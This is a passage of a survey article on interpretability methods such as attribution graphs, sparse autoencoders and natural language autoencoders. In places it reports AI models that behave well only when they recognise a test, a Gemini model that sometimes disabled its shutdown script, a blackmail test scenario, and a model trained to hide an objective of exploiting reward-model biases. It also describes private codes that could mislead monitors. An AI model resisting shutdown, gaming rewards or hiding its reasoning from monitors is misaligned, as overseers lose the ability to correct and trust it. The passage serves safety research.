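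The researchers chose the Dallas example and their other case studies because the method had worked on them. They estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and Goodfire and EleutherAI built their own versions. A review on Neuronpedia reports that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, though with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces.

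### When the replacement works differently

The exact match between a local replacement model and the original is not evidence that they work in the same way. A transcoder that output only zeros would also produce an exact match, because the error nodes would then contain the whole output of every MLP layer. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it reaches the output by the same steps as the original, so that making the same change inside both has the same effect.

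By this measure, attribution graphs are fairly reliable over short distances and much less so over long ones. Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later latents changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but discrepancies grew quickly over the following layers. Larger dictionaries did not help, and showed signs of being slightly less faithful.

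Cross-layer transcoders may also skip steps that the model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If it happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

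The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts largely for the same reason it encourages absorption. The penalty depends on each active latent's strength times the combined length of all the directions it writes, so it is smaller for one latent that writes two directions than for two latents that write one each. Suppose the model writes a direction at layer 5 and uses it to compute another at layer 10. If a single latent at layer 5 can predict both outputs, training pushes toward using it, even though the graph will then lack the step from layer 5 to layer 10. A February 2026 post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, is titled *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

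A separate transcoder for each layer can't take this shortcut, but in Anthropic's tests it was only about as faithful overall as a cross-layer transcoder, and it left more unexplained. For one prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens in the cross-layer graph, compared with 37% in the per-layer graph. The rest in each graph came from error nodes.

### Missing parts of the graph

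Error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text of this kind. Attempts to get past a model's safeguards often use unusual text, so the method may fail on some of the prompts that matter most.

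The graphs also leave out latents that are inactive because something suppressed them. Haiku has latents that promote saying it can't answer a question, and latents for familiar people suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan has to mention that these "can't answer" latents would otherwise have been active. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". That works when someone already suspects what is missing, but nobody can check tens of millions of inactive latents by hand.

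A graph built with frozen attention also doesn't show why a head attends to one word and not another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph showed that a head had copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why the head attended to that name.

### Sparse features for attention

Before a head divides its attention among tokens, it gives each pair of tokens a score, qᵀWk. Here q is the residual stream at the token doing the attending, k is the stream at the token it may attend to, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced q and k with sums of SAE latents. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of latents, with terms

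aᵢbⱼ(dᵢᵀWdⱼ),

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of a latent at each token and dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions. With 100 latents active at each token, there are 10,000 terms to rank.

In the Aunt Sally example, latents for names of aunts and uncles at both tokens contributed strongly to the score. When the researchers suppressed these latents at "Sally" only in the heads' scoring step, Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". They had to edit 3% to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

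Kamath and colleagues also used the method to find a mechanism they had not expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is a certain colour, some heads attend to "banana" if the colour is right, and others if it is wrong. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls a banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. When the question was whether a banana is yellow, replacing a yellow latent with a red one in these heads' scoring step flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

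This approach has its own drawbacks. The number of routes through attention heads between two latents grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so Kamath and colleagues placed an SAE at every layer and traced one layer at a time. This puts the original MLP layers back between the latents, which reintroduces the nonlinearity that transcoders were meant to remove. A token's score also does not fully explain how much attention it receives, because that depends on the other tokens' scores too. A head may attend to one word mainly because the alternatives had low scores.

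Other researchers replace the attention layers themselves. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a substitute called Lorsa, which has thousands of small heads. Only a few are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. They designed it this way because an ordinary head may perform several unrelated functions, and one function may be spread over several heads, much as features are spread over neurons. In the 2026 ICLR version, they report that Lorsa finds cleaner and more specific versions of known kinds of head, including the induction heads that repeat earlier patterns such as "Aunt Sally".

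Their group, OpenMOSS, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that builds such graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. A version of the Dallas graph now includes attention units, and for each unit the tool lists the pairs of latents that contributed most to its score. These units fill the gap left by frozen attention, but they add a second trained approximation, which may differ from the model's mechanism.

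In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for small, interpretable subspaces within an attention head's scoring step. They find that scores are high when features of the two tokens align in these subspaces.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph explains a model's computation on one prompt. Generalising from it is hard because different latents may do the same job on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all of them. A description that applies to every prompt would have to come from the weights between latents, which do not depend on the input.

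The virtual weight between two latents is the dot product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. It is called virtual because the model does not store it. Tens of millions of latents share a residual stream with at most tens of thousands of dimensions, so nearly every pair overlaps a little, including pairs that are never active together. Interference weights are connections that exist because of this crowding and either do nothing useful or make the model's predictions worse. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, and many were to latents with no clear relation to games.

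Restricting the analysis to a narrow task makes the connections between latents easier to interpret. Among latents active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed latents for answers ending in 5. For other tasks, researchers can multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two latents are active together. However, this hides inhibition, because a latent that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as it.

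Turner, Wu and Batson studied interference in a transformer small enough that they could measure its effects directly (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, August 2026). The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million in total. With a correction for the transcoder's error, the expanded model reproduced the original exactly.

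They scored a weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w leading directly to output token j, effectiveness is

½w² E[s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the strength of the source, pⱼ is the probability that the model gives token j, and E is the average over the text. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. With s = 1, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores 0.00002, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, which is 4,000 times as much.

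The model's completion of "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter, is a real example. After "IN" it correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". Since this connection runs directly from an input token to an output token, a badly trained transcoder cannot be the cause of the misleading weight.

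A weight's size was sometimes informative. For example, the largest weights of a latent for Chinese text connected it to Chinese characters and punctuation, and were helpful. Across the whole model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of both.

Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a sparse model that people could read. Deleting the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, which is 17 times the original model's parameter count. When they cut the number of weights to roughly that parameter count, performance suffered badly.

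A better way of choosing weights would probably not change this much. In a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average, though most only slightly. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, so preserving that share would mean keeping around 8 million weights. This estimate treats each weight separately, and removing many at once could do more damage than the sum of their individual effects suggests.

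One alternative is to train transcoders whose latents have few connections from the start, but Turner and colleagues warn that small, readable circuits can misrepresent what a model does. They suspect the main obstacle is the choice of units. If the model handles parts of speech or whole languages as groups, for example, a few connections between groups might replace many between individual tokens and latents. Splitting up the model's weights instead of its activations would not remove interference by itself, because the resulting parts would still pass information through the same crowded residual stream.

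## The argument that dictionary learning is not enough

When Templeton and colleagues called for more efficient algorithms, they assumed that dictionary learning would find a model's features if it were run at sufficient scale. Other critics think that even a perfectly trained dictionary would fall short. Both groups ask for "new methods", and discussions of SAEs often don't distinguish between the two requests.

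### Better algorithms or different methods

Unlimited compute and a perfect optimiser would close the amortisation gap and provide latents for rare concepts. They would not fix absorption, because the merged code has a lower loss than the correct one, so a better optimiser would find it more reliably. Fixing absorption requires a different loss. And if a model doesn't store some of its knowledge as directions, no loss for learning directions will recover that knowledge.

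Oxford AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a similar choice. It notes that not every latent corresponds to a feature that people can interpret and act on, and suggests that researchers may have to either rethink which units a model computes with or query and edit models in ordinary language.

Many people still work on better dictionaries. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) attribute absorption and much of the reconstruction error to training on very broad text, and they train SAEs on medical text alone. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the turn away from SAEs an overcorrection and suggests letting the encoder use earlier tokens, choosing latents by reinforcement learning, and continually adding latents while discarding those that don't help. These ideas are untested, and agarriga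 admits getting no help from SAEs in research on networks small enough to analyse by hand.

### Patterns that the model doesn't use

An ordinary SAE's loss depends only on the activations at one site. Those activations can contain patterns from the data that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model receives people's heights and shoe sizes, and uses height for one prediction and shoe size for another. Tall people tend to have big feet, so one "large person" latent can reconstruct most activations fairly well. That latent captures a correlation in the data, even though the model never combines the two measurements.

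A model's calculations also leave by-products in its activations. Suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer adds the first output to twice each of the others. The result is 1, 4 and 9 for x = 1, 2 and 3, so the model is squaring x. The next layer reads only the direction (1, 2, 2), but an SAE could reconstruct the three outputs exactly with latents along (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). These latents are easy to label "x is above 0", "x is above 1" and "x is above 2". The labels are accurate, but a researcher couldn't tell from them that the model is squaring x.

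*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with authors from more than a dozen organisations, raises the problem that dictionary learning splits up activations but doesn't explain the mechanisms that produce them. According to agarriga, Sharkey's group has since given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and moved to decomposing weights.

A method with quite different assumptions also reconstructs activations well, so good reconstruction doesn't answer the objection. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes an experiment with k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of the nearest cluster. K-means doesn't represent activations as sums of features, yet it explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as early SAEs and less than better ones. StefanHex considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

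Changing latents and watching the model gives better evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas latents for California ones, Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so at least some latents capture something the model uses. StefanHex reports a more general test, which measures how strongly a model responds when researchers push its activations in different directions. It fits the response with an L_p norm, where p = 2 means that no direction has special status. Random directions and principal components showed no special status, but SAE directions and steering directions gave a p of about 2.3. At that value, an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has to be about 5% longer than either alone to have the same effect. This preference is slight, and StefanHex suspects that the model's true features would show a stronger one.

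Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes a case where labels conceal such differences. Two latents in a cross-layer transcoder both respond to "green" and promote words for green. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent feeds later latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when they asked for the hex value of green.

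The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, where a score of 0 means always ranking the right latent first and guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each latent most. The usual way of labelling latents, which relies on these texts, was therefore barely better than guessing at predicting which one matters, at least on groups that the researchers had chosen to be confusing. Adding the tokens that each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to improved the score to 0.355, still closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

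The objection gives researchers a reason to include the model's later computation when they learn or label a dictionary, as transcoders already do in part. It is a weaker reason to abandon data altogether, because researchers can't tell from a weight matrix alone that a direction concerns deception. They have to connect the direction with examples.

Other interpretability methods share this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. The paper points out that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and proposes testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Any replacement for SAEs would have to pass the same tests.

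### Sparsity as a stand-in

Researchers want latents that match the model's own units, or at least latents that people can understand. They have no formula for either, so they train for sparsity, meaning few active latents. Sharkey and colleagues argue that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability. It helps up to a point, but beyond that, training can increase sparsity by merging units that the model keeps separate.

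Leask's coloured shapes show how L0 can be misleading. Replacing 20 separate latents, for ten colours and ten shapes, with 100 combined ones halves L0 from two to one. But if all the combinations are equally common, specifying the active latents still takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), and the combined dictionary has five times as many latents to learn and label.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proposes minimising the number of things each latent influences, rather than L0. Suppose a later layer uses colour for one output and shape for another. Each of the 20 separate latents influences one output, which makes 20 dependencies. Each of the 100 combined latents influences both, which makes 200. The separate latents are therefore better by this criterion, even though their L0 is higher.

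The theory also covers features that mix nonlinearly, where ordinary sparse coding isn't guaranteed to find the right answer. As practical evidence, *Diverse Dictionary Learning* cites Jacobian SAEs (Farnik et al., 2025), which train for sparse dependencies in a similar way. But researchers could over-optimise this measure too. A dictionary might reduce its dependencies by skipping steps of a computation, as cross-layer transcoders seem to do.

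If the problem is the proxy, the natural response is to change the loss and keep the dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs show that this can work. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind called them an optimistic sign because a fairly small change to the loss greatly reduced both absorption and composition. They added that it is extremely hard to tell which of SAEs' faults are fundamental and which can be fixed.

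### Knowledge without a feature

Lewis Smith, a member of that DeepMind team, raised a deeper objection in a personal essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He separates a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong one, that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions. He thinks the weak hypothesis has considerable support. SAE research often also assumes that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If that assumption and the strong hypothesis were both true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely, and people could judge its safety by checking the list.

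Smith doubts that the text that activates a feature is always enough to show what the feature does, or that a feature does the same thing in every context. A program's loop counter has a simple job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A similar feature in a language model would be hard to interpret from examples of text that activate it. In small Pythia models, he found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, although the texts that activated them most suggested something narrower.

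His other argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without any part of it representing that knowledge. A chess program that searches through possible moves may reliably protect its king even if nothing in it represents the rule "protect the king". The rule describes what the search does. A dictionary could contain every direction in such a system and still have no latent for the rule.

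For the same reason, finding a feature often leaves the model's behaviour unexplained. If researchers learn that a model recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature, they still don't know whether the feature only detects Arabic letters or also responds to grammar. Smith therefore wants researchers to study what features do and use that to work out what they represent.

In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have said more confidently that the hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks one objection was probably always fatal to versions that require each feature to have a readable meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature understands the concept. This objection seems too quick as an argument against features in general, because a dot product and a threshold can detect Arabic letters without understanding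 anything, so a chain of explanations can end there. It is still uncertain whether a manageable number of such chains covers most of what a model does.

SAEs don't depend on the strong hypothesis. Smith, who was working on them when he wrote the essay, thought the weak hypothesis and superposition were probably enough to make them worthwhile. The critics' case is also hard to test, because existing experiments can't easily distinguish a model with no complete set of features from one whose features are too alien for people to recognise. agarriga hopes a better theory of how models represent concepts would lead to better SAEs. One candidate treats a concept as a point between several extreme examples instead of as a direction. But Smith's objection, if correct, rules out the ambitious use of SAEs to certify a model as safe by going through all its latents.

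### DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. They reasoned that a major advance should already let researchers do something other methods can't, on tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability. On the tasks they and others had tried, SAEs mostly did worse than simple baselines, and several of the successes involved unusually simple concepts. They gave up hope that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand. They still expected SAEs to help in investigating puzzling behaviour, and would have welcomed dictionaries that took fewer resources to train, even if they were somewhat worse.

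Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who led the auditing exercise with the hidden objective, disputed the inference in a public exchange with the team. He argued that probes built on even a perfect SAE might not generalise better than a linear probe on the raw activations. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. He also considered an ordinary probe a non-interpretability method when nobody examines the direction it learns. If such a method performs better, in his view, the result shows that the task didn't need interpretability and is little evidence about SAEs in particular.

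He suggested a fairer kind of test. Suppose every nurse in a collection of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier trained to distinguish the professions may learn gender instead, since either one predicts the training labels. With an SAE, someone can read descriptions of the latents that the classifier relies on and remove those about gender. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and he acknowledged that the task had been easier than he thought. A member of the DeepMind team doubted that such cases would often arise in practice, since people could usually put the effort into collecting better data.

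The DeepMind researchers replied that they had weighed their own result together with other groups' failures and the known faults of SAEs, rather than relying on a single experiment. They also thought the size of the gap was informative, since a good decomposition should at least have performed almost as well as a linear probe. Marks accepted that people who had expected an exhaustive and accurate list of features should change their minds, but he had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms.

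Neel Nanda, who heads the team, went further in 2025. Introducing an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and argued for a portfolio of methods. Late that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team advised researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

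The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for this recognition, misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this simple steering direction.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded, without needing to look at its activations, that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once the prompt said that shutting down came first, the model always complied.

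*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* applies the same standard to the team's own past work. In 2024 the team judged its SAEs mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity, and it now thinks this taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. The essay still calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but argues that their benefits didn't justify how much the field was investing in them.

That argument is about what the next researcher should work on, and it would hold even if SAEs found many of a model's real features. DeepMind's actions are consistent with this reading. Smith and Nanda supervised *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which uses latents to compare, search and cluster collections of text, and the company released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, well after it changed its priorities.

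*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic standard, which judges every project against methods that ignore a model's internals, favours projects that beat those methods over projects that produce understanding. A tool that needs ten years of development would fail most such tests along the way. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer such work.

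### The ambitious alternative

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work because two models can behave identically in every test when only one is scheming, and researchers could use a mechanistic account to tell them apart. Gao also expects that methods nobody understands will fail without warning on future models. He thinks that understanding a method makes it more likely to keep working, or at least makes its failures easier to foresee.

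Gao argues that ambitious work can measure its progress. One test begins like the usual check of a latent's label, by guessing activations from a written explanation. Researchers then replace the real activations in the original model with these guesses and see whether it still performs well. A vague explanation will produce wrong guesses and make the model's predictions worse. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker versions and have plenty of room to improve.

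Gao's evidence of progress comes from outside dictionary learning. A 2022 study explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team trained models in which most weights are zero, and explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these models are small, the approach can't scale to the largest models, and parts chosen at random are much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits. Gao hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and learn from it how to build the next.

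One can defend ambitious interpretability without defending SAEs or dictionary learning in general. Gao mentions Anthropic's circuit tracing and Jacobian SAEs as promising, but he also mentions weight decomposition and theories of how networks learn.

One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that his goal is coherent. A capable model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would accept good but incomplete explanations, his programme looks much like the pragmatic one. Another commenter suggests a better argument for Gao's approach. Developers who train a model against a simple detector may teach it to hide what the detector measures. With a thorough understanding of the model, they could find the cause of a fault and correct it directly.

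### A vocabulary to reuse

The practical argument for keeping dictionaries is that they describe every activation in the same terms. Once someone has trained and labelled an SAE, a researcher can count how often a latent is active in a million conversations, or use it in an attribution graph, without collecting new examples. A probe covers only one concept, while a model that describes activations in free text can mention anything but may word the same content differently each time, so someone has to judge which descriptions match. Neurons also form a fixed list, but a shorter one than the largest dictionaries. No alternative yet is both as broad and as reusable as a dictionary.

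Anthropic still relied on SAEs in 2026. Its *Circuits Updates* for June of that year calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Its researchers find a worrying transcript, pick out the important latents, and use them to monitor other transcripts. They also describe two practical problems: even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, and many of those concern syntax or particular words.

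They propose averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. With 100 active latents per input, a 300-token turn gives 100 activations to read instead of 30,000. In one test, an open Qwen model answered a number puzzle wrongly. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

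Averaging loses detail, however. When Claude was given a turn's latents and asked to pick that turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. But it preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of the turn 77% of the time.

An SAE's fixed set of latents helps only if it includes the relevant concept. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, another Anthropic group (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the hidden-objective exercise with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained the SAE on general text, without the documents that had taught the model its objective. The SAE had latents for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the objective connecting them, which was to exploit the scoring system's known biases. Their method's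 written descriptions of the activations reliably improved the agent's success rate, but the SAE did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still present their method as a complement to existing tools.

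## Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is the tool that helped the AI auditor when the SAE did not. It encodes an activation as a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents. Researchers can read the text without labelling anything first, but it can be wrong even when it reads fluently.

### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from copies of the model under study. The original model stays frozen and supplies the activations. One copy, the verbaliser, gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of a placeholder token's embedding. It then writes the description one token at a time. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate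 of the original activation.

If z is the description of an activation h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's guess, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

An SAE is trained with the same error term, but here gradients can't pass through the choice of words, so the two copies learn in different ways. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with low error more likely. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and the error of each is compared with the average. If three descriptions give errors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so the first becomes less likely and the other two more likely.

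A fresh copy of the model has never seen an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%. Many SAEs explain a similar share, but the figures are not strictly comparable because NLAs first scale every activation to length 1.

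### Why the text could become a private code

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. With the warm start, training begins from readable summaries, and a penalty then discourages the verbaliser from moving far from that style. The verbaliser also can't succeed just by copying its input, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer.

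Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they did not depend much on exact wording. A code that swaps meanings could still pass this test. For example, the verbaliser could write about cats whenever an activation concerned dogs, and the reconstructor could swap them back. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score can detect such a consistent relabelling, even though the relabelling would mislead every human reader.

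Denamganaï also looked for such conventions by giving a verbaliser's descriptions to a reconstructor from a different NLA. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reconstructor did no worse than the one trained with the verbaliser. For Gemma-3-12B, it did worse on some tests, so the verbaliser and reconstructor trained together had probably developed a partly private code.

### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them on five tasks where the researchers knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only a little, as when the Opus NLA improved from 83% to 86% on one classification task. The Opus NLA explained less variance than the other two but scored best on four of the five tasks. A model that read the original text would probably do well on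 all five, so these tests show that the descriptions retain information, but don't show that an NLA is needed to get it.

Editing a description gives evidence about what the model uses. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

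### Unspoken awareness of being tested

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

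To measure this more widely, the researchers behind Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and a grading model flagged the response if any description referred to a test. It flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, in which Claude never mentioned being tested. It also flagged 26% of responses on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

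The absolute rates mean little, because one flagged token is enough to flag a whole response. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of responses. The topic of a text can also cause a flag. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. Changes in the rate are better evidence. The rate fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered Claude towards or away from awareness of testing.

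### Finding a hidden objective

The hidden-objective audit had a known answer, and its target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in scoring systems. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the objective in 12–15% of runs. According to Anthropic, agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they usually found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

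Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the NLA's training text never mentioned it. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the study, and the name could have come from them rather than from the activation. The descriptions did depend on the choice of activation, though, since those from NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the scoring system behind them.

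### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false claims about the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors are usually related to the text's subject, and claims about themes are more accurate than claims about names or quotations.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In one test, a judge that saw only the description had to pick the text's true continuation from ten options. In another, a judge compared each claim in the description with the text.

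| Model | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Both columns can be high because a wrong detail can carry correct information. From the name of a Korean chronicle, the reconstructor can infer that the text concerns Korean history, whether or not the chronicle appears in it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

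More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in three open models, and they propose a different reward because the usual one does not reward some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and that both the activation and any guess at it have length 1. The text "right or up" rules out two directions, and a guess halfway between the remaining two has an expected squared error of about 0.59. The text "left or right" also rules out two, but the remaining two are opposite, so every guess has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no text.

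Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the text "left or right" is now enough for the reconstructor to identify the direction as right. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims, but it still does not directly reward truth.

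*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) adds a short final stage of training in which a judge rewards claims that the text supports and penalises ones that it contradicts. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

A judge can only check claims about the text, but auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims about the text are more often true. They also look for confirmation from other methods.

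### Whether the descriptions add to the transcript

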